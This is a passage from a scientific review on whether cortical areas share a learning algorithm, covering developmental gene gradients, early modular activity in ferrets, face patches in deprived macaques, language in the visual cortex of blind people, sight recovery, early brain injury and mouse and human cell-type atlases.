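A study from Nenad Sestan's group at Yale, published in *Nature* in July 2026, proposes a mechanism that would apply to all the primary areas. *Cortical territories compete in developmental space race* (Barker, 2026) reports that the group found two competing gene programmes in fetal human and macaque brains. One promotes association cortex, the regions that combine information from several senses and support abstract thought. This programme starts near the frontal and temporal poles and spreads inwards. Input from the thalamus then triggers the other, which suppresses the first in certain places and leaves islands of sensory and motor cortex.

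The group tested this in mice engineered to lack the structures that connect the thalamus to the sensorimotor cortex. The association areas of these mice expanded, as they did in mice without *SATB2* or *ZBTB18*, two genes involved in cortical development. In *Two gradients, one cortex*, a commentary on an earlier preprint of the work, Paxinos and Kassem (2026) add that losing either gene abolished the projections from the thalamus to the cortex. They describe the association programme as the default state of the cortex.

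The borders between sensorimotor and association cortex may depend partly on two proteins that guide growing fibres. SEMA7A is concentrated in sensorimotor cortex and PLXNC1 in association cortex. Mouse neurons from the two regions repelled each other in a dish, but not when they came from mice missing either protein.

These mice seem to contradict the *Gbx2* mice, which kept their cortical subdivisions without thalamic input. The conflict may arise mostly because the experiments measured different things. Broad front-to-back gradients could survive the loss of the thalamus even if the sensory islands did not. Zoltán Molnár, a developmental neuroscientist at Oxford who was not involved in Sestan's study, told Barker that the model remains incomplete until it accounts for the development of the thalamus.

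If association cortex is the default and thalamic input induces the sensory areas, then much of the cortex starts from a common state, as O'Leary proposed. But the induced programme changes the activity of many genes, and some of them could affect how connections learn, so the shared toolkit of Marcus and colleagues remains possible. The genes described so far are mostly involved in position, fibre guidance and the timing of growth. For instance, Qian and colleagues found that layer 4 neurons in V1 begin forming synapses unusually early. Under the middle position, this timing can count as a setting.

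### Activity before the eyes and ears open

Gene activity is an indirect guide to what a circuit does. Developing cortex is also electrically active long before the senses supply much information, and researchers can compare this activity across areas without finding a suitable stimulus for each. *Common modular architecture across diverse cortical areas in early development* (Powell, Hein and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison in ferrets aged 21 to 24 days, one to two weeks before their eyes and ear canals open. The researchers made neurons produce a protein that glows when the cell is active, and filmed five areas under light anaesthesia: the primary areas for vision, hearing and touch (V1, A1 and S1) and two association areas, the posterior parietal cortex and the prefrontal cortex.

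Activity in all five areas came in bursts made up of separate bright patches, or modules, each a few hundred micrometres wide. To measure their spacing, the researchers compared each image with shifted copies of itself. The match is worst at a shift of half the spacing, when bright patches lie over dark gaps.

They also estimated how many independent patterns the activity contained:

d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

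Here λᵢ is the amount of variation that the *i*th pattern explains. If ten patterns explain equal amounts, d is 10. If one pattern explains 90 per cent of the variation and another explains the remaining 10 per cent, d is about 1.2.

| Area | Spacing of modules (mm) | Brightness of modules relative to surroundings | Independent patterns (d) | Correlation between nearby neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
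| Visual (V1) | 0.86 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 0.73 |
| Auditory (A1) | 0.84 | 3.1 | 10.1 | 0.67 |
| Touch (S1) | 0.83 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 0.49 |
| Posterior parietal | 0.87 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 0.77 |
| Prefrontal | 0.92 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 0.67 |

The spacing and regularity of the modules did not differ significantly between areas. In all five areas, modules up to at least two millimetres apart tended to switch on and off together. The touch cortex differed somewhat, with fainter modules and weaker correlations between neighbouring neurons. This may be because it was more developed, since touch signals reach the cortex earlier than visual and auditory signals.

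Early activity in prefrontal cortex shows the same hallmarks of modular organisation as V1, so those hallmarks can't come from the eye alone. This is some of the best evidence for uniformity beyond the senses, because prefrontal cortex is where a sceptic would most expect a different circuit. In V1, the early patterns also predict features of the later map of edge angles. Powell and colleagues suggest that circuits within each area generate the modules independently, giving a "pluripotent cortical substrate" on which different inputs can build different maps.

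Their result also affects how to interpret the rewired ferrets. A1 already has a modular layout at this age, so visual input may have produced a map of angles there by taking over an existing pattern. But the modules of A1 and V1 have almost the same spacing in normal animals, so the much sparser pinwheels in rewired A1 need another explanation, such as coarser input or the effects of the surgery.

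The study used only four to six animals per area, so it could easily have missed a real difference. *Developmental maturation of millimeter-scale functional networks across brain areas* (2025), a follow-up by Powell, Hein and colleagues, added ferrets aged 27 to 32 and 39 to 43 days. With all ages combined, the spacing in prefrontal cortex differed significantly from that in both V1 and A1.

Activity remained modular in every area throughout these three weeks, although the modules became weaker and less regular. Outside V1, distant modules became less coordinated and the number of independent patterns grew, while V1 kept its long-range coordination and nearly the same number of patterns. Powell and colleagues think that visual input, which becomes organised around edges at this stage, may have reinforced the modules already there. The largest changes in touch cortex came earlier than those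 in the other areas.

Human newborns don't show such a clear order. *Precision Functional Mapping of the Individual Human Brain Near Birth* found that sensory and motor areas, which mature early by several other measures, were arranged no more consistently from one baby to the next than association areas were. However, consistency may be a poor measure of maturity.

As with the maps in rewired A1, we can infer little about the full learning rule from modules, because they can form wherever nearby cells excite one another and more distant ones inhibit one another. Spontaneous activity also makes it harder to conclude that a feature is innate just because it is present at birth. *Stereotyped Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Spontaneous Activity in Visual Cortex* reports that complex sequences of activity recur for hours in young ferrets before their eyes open. These sequences could shape connections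 that strengthen when cells fire together, so a circuit may have learned a good deal before the animal sees anything.

### Faces, scenes and written words

Evolved modularity makes its strongest predictions about cortical areas that specialise in particular categories. Adult humans and macaques have patches of visual cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects, and other patches for bodies and for scenes. These patches lie in roughly the same places in every individual of a species. Recognising faces also matters so much to primates that an innate circuit dedicated to it would make sense.

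In an experiment published in 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues tested this by raising macaques that never saw a face (described in Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024, *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*). Caretakers wore masks but left their hands and bodies visible. Dividers hid the other monkeys, though the infants could still hear and smell them. After a year, brain scans showed no face patches. Patches for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in their usual places, so the visual system was not generally damaged. The monkeys also looked mainly at hands, whereas normally raised monkeys look mainly at faces. When the face-deprived monkeys later saw faces, their face-selective regions never became as strong as those of normally raised monkeys.

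Even normally raised monkeys don't start life with detectable face patches. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* followed four infants that lived among other monkeys, scanning two of them intensively from the age of ten days to more than two years. Arcaro and Livingstone date the earliest selectivity for still pictures of faces to about 200 days of age. Single neurons that prefer faces appear much earlier, at five and a half weeks, but they may be responding to simpler shapes that faces contain.

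However, *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that spent several months without seeing faces but still preferred to look at them. Both findings can be right if circuits outside the cortex direct a young animal's gaze towards faces and the cortex then learns from what the animal sees.

The age at which researchers first detect selective visual responses in human infants depends on the method. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* reports usable scans from nine babies aged three to eight months who watched short films, eight of whom had regions that responded more strongly to faces or scenes, in a layout like that of adults. Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, combined two sets of scans, from 65 infants in total, the youngest under three months old, and concluded that face-selective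 responses emerge early. But in *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, scalp electrodes detected a distinct response to faces only after four months of age.

Arcaro and Livingstone object that films of faces and scenes also differ in their shapes and in where movement occurs, so the infant scans may have picked up a preference for these simpler features. Even if the responses are specific to faces, a three-month-old has already seen many faces. The scans therefore put an upper limit on how long any learning takes, but they don't show that a face area can form without learning.

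Scenes allow a slightly sharper test, because looking at a room and moving through it are separate experiences. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* reports scene-selective regions in babies aged two to nine months, before they can get around by themselves. These regions evidently develop without practice at navigating, but the babies could have learned from watching the world as adults carried them about.

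Reading is the clearest case of a function that a brain area cannot have evolved to perform. Writing is only a few thousand years old, yet people who can read have a region specialised for text in a consistent place, and people who can't read lack it. Similarly, Arcaro and Livingstone report that young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart developed patches for them in consistent locations, and that children who had played a great deal of Pokémon developed regions selective for its characters.

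An innate map of the visual field that is not specific to faces could explain why face patches form in the same place in every monkey. The visual areas of newborn macaques already contain such maps. The parts that represent the centre of gaze respond more strongly to small, curved shapes, and those that represent the edges of the visual field to long, straight ones. Primates look directly at faces, which have many curves, while the walls and horizons of a scene fill the periphery. Arcaro and Livingstone extend this account to the whole cortex, proposing that higher areas form by repeating the same mapping rules. Their evidence is much stronger for vision than for areas involved in planning or language.

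Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained an image-recognition network after removing every picture that contained a face. The network still developed units selective for faces, although they were less specialised than usual. Some selectivity for faces can therefore arise as a by-product of learning about other things, so finding weak face patches in a monkey that had never seen a face would not by itself establish an evolved face module.

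### What would count against a shared algorithm

Cortical areas can have innate boundaries and still share a learning algorithm, because most of what defines an area is separate from its learning rule. A genome can fix where V1 lies, how many cells it has, which fibres reach it and when its synapses begin to form. None of this determines what makes those synapses strengthen or weaken afterwards. The FGF8 experiments and the sharp border of V1 are therefore not evidence against the middle position, but they do make it hard to argue that all areas are identical before input arrives.

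It would be a more serious problem if the cortex held useful knowledge before it had any chance to learn. An example would be a patch of cortex that could distinguish one face from another in an animal that had never seen patterned light. General preferences for curves would not explain that ability. Experimenters would also have to rule out learning from spontaneous activity, perhaps by disrupting that activity before birth. Such a result would count mainly against learning from scratch, since areas with innate knowledge could still share a rule for improving it.

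To challenge the shared algorithm itself, researchers would need to find areas that change by different rules. They could take slices of visual and prefrontal cortex from young animals, stimulate the same type of connection in the same pattern, and measure how its strength changes. A faster change in one slice would be a difference in settings. It would be much stronger evidence if visual connections strengthened whenever two cells fired together, while changes in prefrontal connections depended on some other signal instead. The slices would have to match in maturity as well as age, because two areas at different points on the same developmental schedule could look as if they followed different rules. In ferrets, for example, touch cortex develops ahead of the other areas.

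## People with sensory loss or early brain injury

People born blind offer a test of whether visual cortex can learn to handle language without surgery to redirect nerve fibres. Their visual cortex, in the occipital lobe at the back of the brain, develops without signals from the eyes, while they hear, touch and talk like anyone else.

### Braille and the visual cortex

Braille letters are patterns of up to six raised dots that readers feel with a fingertip. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and others scanned the brains of people who had been blind since early life, using blood flow as a sign of neural activity, and found that V1 became active when these people read Braille. *How the Blind "See" Braille* (Sadato, 2005) reviews this work and a later comparison of people who had lost their sight at different ages. Touch tasks activated higher visual areas regardless of when people had lost their sight,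 but activated V1 only in those who had lost it before the age of 16.

Activity in V1 doesn't prove that a blind person uses it to read Braille. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) is a better test. A coil held against the scalp produces magnetic pulses that make the neurons beneath it fire, which disrupts whatever they were doing. If the area contributes to a task, performance should suffer. In the classic experiment, published in 1997 as *Functional relevance of cross-modal plasticity in blind humans*, pulses over the occipital lobe made people who were blind from an early age worse at reading Braille. *Transcranial brain stimulation* recounts that the pulses had no such effect on sighted people who felt embossed Roman letters. In a follow-up, people who had gone blind later in life were also unaffected.

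Voss (2013), in *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*, describes a blind woman, an expert Braille reader, who lost all ability to read it after a stroke damaged both occipital lobes. This is striking evidence that she needed the visual cortex to read Braille, though it comes from one person, and a stroke can also cut fibres that pass through the damaged area.

Another single case had the opposite result. Silson, Gouws and colleagues, in *In a Case of Longstanding Low Vision Regions of Visual Cortex*, studied an adult with very poor sight who can read both magnified print and Braille. Touching Braille activated regions of this person's visual cortex, but TMS indicated that they played no causal role in telling the characters apart. The person still had some vision, so the result may not apply to people born blind, but it does show that a scan can be misleading by itself.

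### Sentences in the visual cortex

Reading Braille takes touch, attention, memory and language at once, so studying it can't show which of them involves the visual cortex. In *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults* (2011), Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues separated language from the rest by making the language task the easiest.

In the first experiment, nine people born blind, one who had lost sight before the age of three, and 22 sighted people listened to short stories and answered true-or-false questions about them. In the comparison task, they matched snippets of speech played backwards. They got 82 per cent of the story questions right but only 54 per cent of the matches. In the second experiment, 11 people born blind and 17 sighted people listened to five kinds of recording. After each recording, they heard a short probe and decided whether it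 had occurred in the recording.

| Recording | Grammar | Real content words | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Yes | Yes | 82% |
| Sentences with nonsense content words | Yes | No | 80% |
| Lists of words | No | Yes | 80% |
| Lists of nonsense words | No | No | 72% |
| Backward speech | No | No | 76% |

Areas in the left occipital lobe of the blind participants responded more to recordings with grammar and more to those with real words. If the visual cortex had been responding to effort, it should have been most active for the lists of nonsense words. The usual language areas of sighted people showed the same pattern as the blind participants' left occipital areas. An area on the right that responded to sound showed no difference in response between the five kinds of recording.

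For the comparison with language areas, the researchers located three occipital regions separately in each person. They could find each region in only seven or eight of the 11 blind participants and left the others out of that part of the analysis, so it describes the people with the clearest responses. However, the cortex around V1, which the researchers outlined by anatomy alone, was also sensitive to grammar and to real words.

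Sadato reports a TMS experiment from 2004 that tested whether blind people use the activity in their visual cortex. Participants heard a noun such as "apple" and had to supply a suitable verb. Among nine people who had lost their sight before age four, the average error rate rose from about 10 per cent with sham stimulation to 16 per cent with pulses aimed at the left V1. It hardly changed in nine sighted people. Most of the errors were in meaning, and very few were in pronunciation. The visual cortex seems to help with the task, but the blind participants still got most answers right during the pulses.

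It is less clear what early visual areas contribute in people born blind. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that these areas respond to spoken words, but that their patterns of activity carry little information about fine differences in meaning. One possibility is that they deal with whole sentences more than with single words.

The age at which people go blind matters here too. A companion study, *A Sensitive Period for Language in the Visual Cortex* (Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 2011), found that left visual areas preferred sentences to backward speech only in people born blind, not in people who had lost their sight later. The cut-off age is hard to determine because researchers define their groups inconsistently. Voss points out that some studies count people who went blind at 14 as early blind, while others count people who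 went blind at seven as late blind. Many studies leave out everyone who lost their sight between about five and 16.

### Bedny's pluripotent cortex

In *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017), Marina Bedny, who led both language studies, proposes more generally that cortical areas start life able to take on very different functions, including ones as different from vision as grammar and mathematics. Saccone, Tian and Bedny restate this proposal in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent* (2024).

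On this view, an area's function depends on the information it receives while it develops, and its long-range connections limit which information can reach it. V1 normally receives many signals from the visual thalamus. Without them, signals from frontal areas involved in language or reasoning may dominate, and the visual cortex learns to use those instead.

Bedny's scans are consistent with such a route, whereas the surgically rewired ferrets got their new input from below, through the thalamus. When 10 people born blind lay at rest, activity in their language-sensitive visual areas tracked activity in frontal language areas more closely than it did in sighted people, and tracked activity in the auditory cortex less closely. But a correlation at rest doesn't show which way the signals travel, or whether a third area drives both.

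*Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compared resting brain scans of 30 blind adults, 50 blindfolded sighted adults and 475 infants about two weeks old to test whether blindness creates this link with the frontal lobes. Visual areas were more closely coupled with the prefrontal cortex than with the areas for hearing, touch and movement in blind adults, and the reverse was true in sighted adults. The infants' higher visual areas resembled those of the blind adults, while their V1 fell between the two adult groups. So the link is probably present at birth and weakens later through either vision or ordinary maturation, though the design can't separate the two.

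In blind adults, visual areas that respond to language are coupled most strongly with frontal areas for language, and those that respond to mathematics with frontal areas for mathematics. The infants had no such pairing, which suggests that the genome supplies a rough connection and that the areas specialise later.

The language results matter more for cortical uniformity than the Braille results do. Touch and vision both involve working out shapes from patterns of neighbouring signals, so similar circuits might suit both. Processing grammar is much less like vision. If the visual cortex really does it, cortex with quite different local anatomy from the language areas can learn at least part of what those areas do.

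Bedny and her co-authors were cautious about what their results show. The visual cortex might acquire the special circuits that language needs, or language might not need special circuits. Their experiments also didn't isolate recursion, the nesting of phrases inside phrases, which some linguists consider the distinctive feature of human language. And the blind participants' usual language areas worked normally, so the visual cortex may assist those areas without being able to replace them. Studying a person born blind who lost the left-hemisphere language areas in childhood would be a better test. If that person's language depended on the left visual cortex, it would be hard to argue that the visual cortex only assists.

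### Was the ability there all along?

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, reject the idea that the cortex reassigns areas to new functions. They argue that a true reassignment must meet three conditions. The area must receive an input it lacks in a typical brain (or, in motor cortex, send a new output). It must perform a computation it doesn't otherwise perform. And the rest of the brain must use the result to guide behaviour. They think most famous cases fail at least one of these conditions, and that what looks like a takeover is usually an existing input or ability growing stronger.

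Their clearest example comes from mice. Researchers destroyed one whisker's barrel in the touch cortex and watched whether the neighbouring barrels took over. No additional cells became tuned to that whisker. Some cells in the neighbouring barrels already responded to it, and they responded more strongly only after the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on that one.

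Makin and Krakauer apply the same reasoning to a classic experiment by Hubel and Wiesel. If a kitten grows up with one eye sewn shut, nearly all its V1 cells end up responding only to the open eye, and the kitten sees very poorly with the sewn eye after it is reopened. Most V1 cells in a normal kitten respond to both eyes, so the open eye was connected to them from the start. Textbooks nevertheless often describe the result as the open eye taking over cortex that belonged to the closed one.

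The evidence from rewired ferrets is harder to dismiss, because their auditory cortex received a new input and developed a new map. Makin and Krakauer object that the animals' main task required only detecting a light, which auditory circuits might manage without new computation. Their objection somewhat underrates the experiments, because the ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, and rewired hamsters could tell patterns apart.

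Some researchers argue that V1 in blind people may just amplify touch and sound signals that it receives in everyone. Findings in sighted people support this. Qin and Yu (2013), in *Neural Pathways Conveying Novisual Information to the Visual Cortex*, review experiments in which touch and sound activated higher visual areas of sighted people, and in which TMS over one such area made them worse at judging the angle of a grating by touch. In *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch*, sighted volunteers wore blindfolds for five days. By the fifth day, TMS over the occipital lobe impaired their ability to tell Braille characters apart. A day after the blindfolds came off, it no longer did. Five days is probably too short for new long-distance fibres to grow, which suggests that the volunteers were using existing pathways.

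Visual cortex can help with reading by touch even in people who can see. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* followed 29 sighted adults through a nine-month Braille course. TMS over a visual area that specialises in written words made nine of them less accurate at reading Braille by touch. The area apparently processes words read by either sight or touch.

In blind people, many higher visual areas also keep their usual speciality. The area that responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people responds to the feel of hands, and the area for visual motion responds to moving sounds. This counts against the strictest version of uniformity, under which any area should be able to take on any function. It fits the view that areas share an algorithm but differ in their connections to the rest of the brain, provided those connections can explain why the body area still specialises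 in bodies. It also fits evolved modularity.

Makin and Krakauer also doubt the TMS evidence. In the 1997 experiment, pulses over the occipital lobe doubled the errors in Braille reading and disrupted it more than pulses over the part of the touch cortex that serves the reading hand. They argue that it would be odd for the visual cortex to matter more for touch than the touch cortex does, and that the effects of repeated pulses spread to connected areas. The spread is a reasonable worry, but the objection based on touch cortex is weaker than it seems, because the visual cortex could be contributing to the language side of reading.

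#### Deaf cats

Experiments on deaf cats avoid some of these problems, because researchers can switch off a small patch of cortex by cooling it. One study compared three deaf cats with three hearing ones. The deaf cats were better at locating lights far out to the side and at detecting motion, but not at the other visual tasks. Cooling an area that normally locates sounds removed their advantage in locating lights, while cooling a second auditory area removed their advantage in detecting motion. Cooling A1 made no difference.

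A further study used three cats that had become deaf soon after birth. When the researchers cooled another auditory area, one that normally locates sounds, the cats could hardly locate lights on the side opposite the cooled area. Cooling it did not affect the vision of hearing cats. But cooling a visual area left both groups unable to locate the lights, so the auditory cortex still depended on ordinary visual processing.

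Makin and Krakauer argue that these areas still locate things, but using a different sense. That seems right, but the auditory cortex's role in behaviour has changed even if its computation has not, because a deaf cat depends on it to locate a light and a hearing cat does not.

#### Replies to the critique

Some animals blinded at birth do grow new inputs to the visual system. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* reports that 63 per cent of V1 neurons respond to sound in hamsters that lost their eyes at birth. Fibres from the auditory midbrain grow into the visual thalamus, which keeps its normal connections with V1. Opossums blinded at birth develop direct connections to V1 from the auditory and touch parts of the thalamus. This meets the first of the three conditions, though hamsters and opossums are born at a much earlier stage of development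 than humans.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, reply to the argument about humans. They accept the three conditions as a reasonable standard for reorganisation in the strict sense, and don't claim that anyone has conclusively demonstrated a new computation. But they doubt that strengthening existing inputs could explain why blind people's visual cortex responds to grammar, or why its activity changes with the difficulty of a maths problem. Similar language tasks don't activate the visual cortex in sighted people, and blind people with stronger occipital responses do better on grammar tests. One of the reviewers, Mengyu Tian, has also written with Bedny.

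Both sides of this dispute can use the infant scans. Visual and frontal areas are already linked at birth, as Makin and Krakauer would expect. But an old connection can still carry new information, and a circuit that learns from that information may compute something it otherwise wouldn't.

The critique is a stronger argument against Bedny's proposal than against cortical uniformity. Makin and Krakauer suggest that primary sensory areas perform much the same basic operations on whatever input they get, which is close to the narrow claim by Saxe and others that these areas share a learning algorithm. They are more doubtful about the rest of the cortex, and leave open whether the ferret experiment would have worked if the visual signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex. They also deny that cortex can take on unrelated functions, even when it is young. The main evidence against them on this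 point is the language results in blind people, which are suggestive but not decisive.

### When sight or hearing returns

Some children are born with cataracts so dense that they can perceive only diffuse light. Makin and Krakauer note that children who had them removed as late as age 12 could see something immediately, and were even susceptible to some of the usual visual illusions. If other functions had permanently taken over their visual cortex, the surgery should have achieved little. Some light had reached these children's eyes before surgery, so Makin and Krakauer also cite a study of fish in which working visual circuits formed without any activity during development. But fish have no neocortex, so the study is weak evidence about how much of V1 is innate.

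Recovery is also far from complete. In babies born with dense cataracts in both eyes, every week of delay before surgery reduces how sharply they eventually see. They also have lasting trouble with more complex visual tasks. The same period without sight does less harm later in childhood, and adults often recover fully.

*Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* (2024) looked for traces of early blindness in V1. The researchers tested 14 people who were born with dense cataracts and had gone without useful vision for one month to almost 18 years. At least three years had passed since their surgery. The researchers compared them with 15 people whose cataracts had developed later and 29 people with normal sight.

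Participants saw a striped disc flash briefly in one quarter of the visual field, sometimes together with a burst of noise. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the first response of the visual cortex, 50 to 100 milliseconds after the flash, which is probably too early for much feedback from higher areas. The upper and lower halves of the visual field activate opposite sides of the fold that contains most of V1, so the researchers calculated

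ΔC1 = v(lower) − v(upper)

where v is the average voltage after a flash in that half of the field. The subtraction removes any activity that doesn't depend on where the flash appeared, including a general response to the noise.

With the flash alone, the group born with cataracts had a ΔC1 of about 1.7 microvolts at one electrode over the visual cortex, which was not reliably different from the 2.4 microvolts in their sighted counterparts. A noise from the same side as the flash reduced the cataract group's response by an estimated 2.1 microvolts, eliminating it. Noise did not suppress the response in any other group.

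The normal response to the flash alone supports Makin and Krakauer, since V1 had kept or regained its map of the visual field. But sound could still interfere with that map many years after surgery, and only in people who had lacked vision from birth, so early blindness had a lasting effect. The researchers suspect that extra connections from the thalamus are responsible. The finding doesn't show that V1 does anything useful with sound. All the groups reacted faster to a flash with a noise than to a flash alone, so the benefit of combining the two senses evidently doesn't arise in V1.

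Cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve directly, also let many children who were born deaf understand speech. They work best when implanted in the first year of life, but can still restore a reasonable amount of hearing after the age of seven. In deaf cats with implants, one of the auditory areas that had supported their superior vision still responded to sound about as well as it did in hearing cats, though a few of its cells continued to respond to light.

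### Losing part of the brain early

Early brain injury tests the flexibility of the cortex differently from sensory loss, because it destroys the tissue that would normally process an input but leaves the input intact. According to Makin and Krakauer, most babies who have a perinatal stroke, which occurs between the middle of pregnancy and the first month after birth, have lifelong problems with movement, thinking or other abilities. We would expect them to recover well if any patch of young cortex could do any job.

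Language is a partial exception. Most people rely mainly on the left hemisphere for it, but some children who had a large stroke there around birth speak and understand normally. When they process language, scans show activity in the right-hemisphere mirror image of the usual frontal area. Children who can lie still in a scanner and follow a language task have probably recovered better than average, so these studies may make good outcomes look more common than they are.

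Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children by removing or disconnecting an entire hemisphere, an operation called hemispherectomy. Here too, language can move from the left hemisphere to the matching areas on the right. These cases are better evidence than a scan that the right hemisphere is being used for language, because any language that remains after the left is removed or disconnected can't come from the left. Without scans from before the illness, though, nobody can tell when language moved, since years of seizures may have pushed it to the right before the operation.

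Makin and Krakauer also describe a person born without a left temporal lobe, which normally contains much of the language network. This person's brain responded to sentences only in the right temporal and frontal lobes. The same areas are active in ordinary people, but less strongly than those on the left, and some healthy people use mainly the right hemisphere for language. Children with early damage to the right hemisphere can also have language problems. Makin and Krakauer conclude that the right hemisphere was able to process language all along.

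They may be right, but activity in a healthy right hemisphere doesn't prove that it could support language alone, just as activity in a blind person's V1 doesn't prove that V1 processes grammar. The right hemisphere could have started with a minor role in language and learned the rest. The case also has no baseline, since this person never had a left temporal lobe.

Language moves to its mirror-image area, not to an arbitrary patch of healthy cortex. We would expect this if the cortex used one algorithm with local wiring, because the two areas have similar connections. We would also expect it under the shared toolkit of Marcus and colleagues, because mirror-image areas should have the same tools.

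Adults who lose most of their language to a left-hemisphere stroke can also begin to use the matching areas on the right, but they recover much less than children do. One explanation is that the cortex learns more slowly with age, which could be a change in one setting of a uniform algorithm. The other is that the two hemispheres have become different by adulthood. The left and right language areas of adults have measurably different connections, but Makin and Krakauer consider it unclear which explanation is correct, or whether both are.

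## Cell types and wiring across the cortex and the deep brain

An adult's left and right language areas have measurably different connections, but they could still be made of the same cell types. Neuroscientists have sorted neurons by type across whole brains, so they can now check how far cortical areas share cell types. They can also compare the cortex with the hypothalamus and brainstem, where the genome specifies many circuits in detail.

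### Sorting neurons by the genes they use

Anatomists used to classify neurons by shape, position, connections and a few proteins. This worked very well in the retina, where they found dozens of types, many with a specific job. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, recount that this success raised expectations for the cortex. Richard Masland, a retina researcher, estimated in 2004 that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types.

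The newer method measures messenger RNA. Nearly all of an animal's neurons carry the same genes, but each copies only some of them into RNA. Researchers break up the tissue, tag the RNA from each cell or nucleus, and sequence it to measure how active each gene was in that cell. Software groups cells with similar gene activity and keeps splitting the groups until a stopping rule applies. Each final group, or cluster, is a provisional cell type.

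Researchers can't tell where each cell was once the tissue is broken up, so they also label RNA in intact slices, as Qian and colleagues did with fetal cortex. *Brain Spatial Genomics Atlases* describes one such technique, MERFISH, which gives each chosen gene a barcode and reads the barcodes over many rounds of fluorescent imaging.

Three atlases of the whole mouse brain appeared in December 2023. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) sequenced about seven million cells from 317 mice and kept the best four million. They sorted these into 5,322 clusters, which they grouped into 338 subclasses and 34 classes. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) used a different procedure to sort 4.4 million nuclei from 55 mice into 4,998 clusters. In both of these atlases,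 at least 97 per cent of the clusters were neuronal.

In *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) imaged about ten million cells in place and found 5,275 of Yao's clusters. Their total does not independently confirm Yao's, because they used Yao's clusters to label their cells.

Kimberly Siletti and others published a human atlas the same year. They took more than three million nuclei from about 100 sites in three donors' brains and sorted them into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. Neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain were again highly diverse. According to *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia*, a consortium funded by the US National Institutes of Health is now building standardised atlases for humans, macaques, marmosets and mice.

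### Where the variety lies

In all three mouse atlases, the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most cell types. The table shows how Yao and colleagues grouped the neurons. The second and third rows overlap because some neurons at the front of the hypothalamus closely resemble neighbouring ones outside it.

| Neurons | Subclasses | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory: cortex, including hippocampus and olfactory areas | 38 | 517 |
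| Inhibitory: cortex, striatum and nearby structures | 52 | 1,051 |
| Both kinds: hypothalamus and part of the amygdala | 73 | 1,404 |
| Excitatory: thalamus and the neighbouring habenula | 10 | 148 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine: midbrain and hindbrain | 84 | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory: midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 75 | 1,040 |

Differences in volume do not explain the pattern. The cortex in this broad sense has 4 to 15 times the volume of the other major structures, but its excitatory neurons form about a third as many clusters as the corresponding group in the midbrain and hindbrain.

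The stopping rule used by Langlieb and colleagues might explain some of it. They stopped splitting a group when fewer than three genes clearly distinguished its parts. If gene activity changes gradually from one cortical area to the next, with no gene switching cleanly on or off, the rule may count neurons from opposite ends of the cortex as one type. Yao and colleagues gave the midbrain and hindbrain extra rounds of sorting because many large neurons there had died during preparation. They also found that types within the deep regions resemble one another more than types within the cortex do, and warn that some clusters may not be true cell types.

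A coarser rule would therefore merge more of the deep clusters. Judging roughly from the levels of Yao's atlas, this would shrink the deep brain's lead but not eliminate it. The excitatory group in the midbrain and hindbrain has 2.8 times as many clusters as the cortical one, 2.2 times as many subclasses and 1.5 times as many classes. Subclasses are also much more reliable than clusters. When Yao and colleagues had software reassign cells to their types, the median accuracy was 98 per cent for subclasses and 87 per cent for clusters.

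It is less obvious whether the deep brain is more diverse at any one spot. Yao and colleagues counted more clusters in a single cortical area than in many of the small clumps of neurons, called nuclei, that make up the hypothalamus and brainstem. So the deep brain could be diverse because it has so many nuclei. But a cortical area is usually much larger than a nucleus. Zhang and colleagues avoided this difference in size by counting the subclasses among each cell's 50 nearest neighbours, and found more variety in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain than in the cortex.

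### Chen and Macosko's scaling laws

Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who co-wrote the Langlieb atlas, propose that Byrnes's two subsystems grow in different ways. The learning subsystem grows by adding copies of the same units. The steering subsystem, in which they include the pallidum, a structure next to the striatum, grows by adding new types. They express this as a power law, which we can write as

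T = cN^b

where T is the number of cell types in a region, N is its number of neurons, and c and b are constants. On a graph with logarithmic axes the law is a straight line with slope b. Chen and Macosko describe b as below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem, but they don't give values.

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.2 for learning regions and 1.2 for steering regions, and that one region of each kind has a million neurons of 100 types. With ten times as many neurons, the learning region would have about 158 types (100 × 10^0.2) and the steering region about 1,585 (100 × 10^1.2). The average number of neurons per type would rise from 10,000 to about 63,000 in the learning region and fall to about 6,300 in the steering region.

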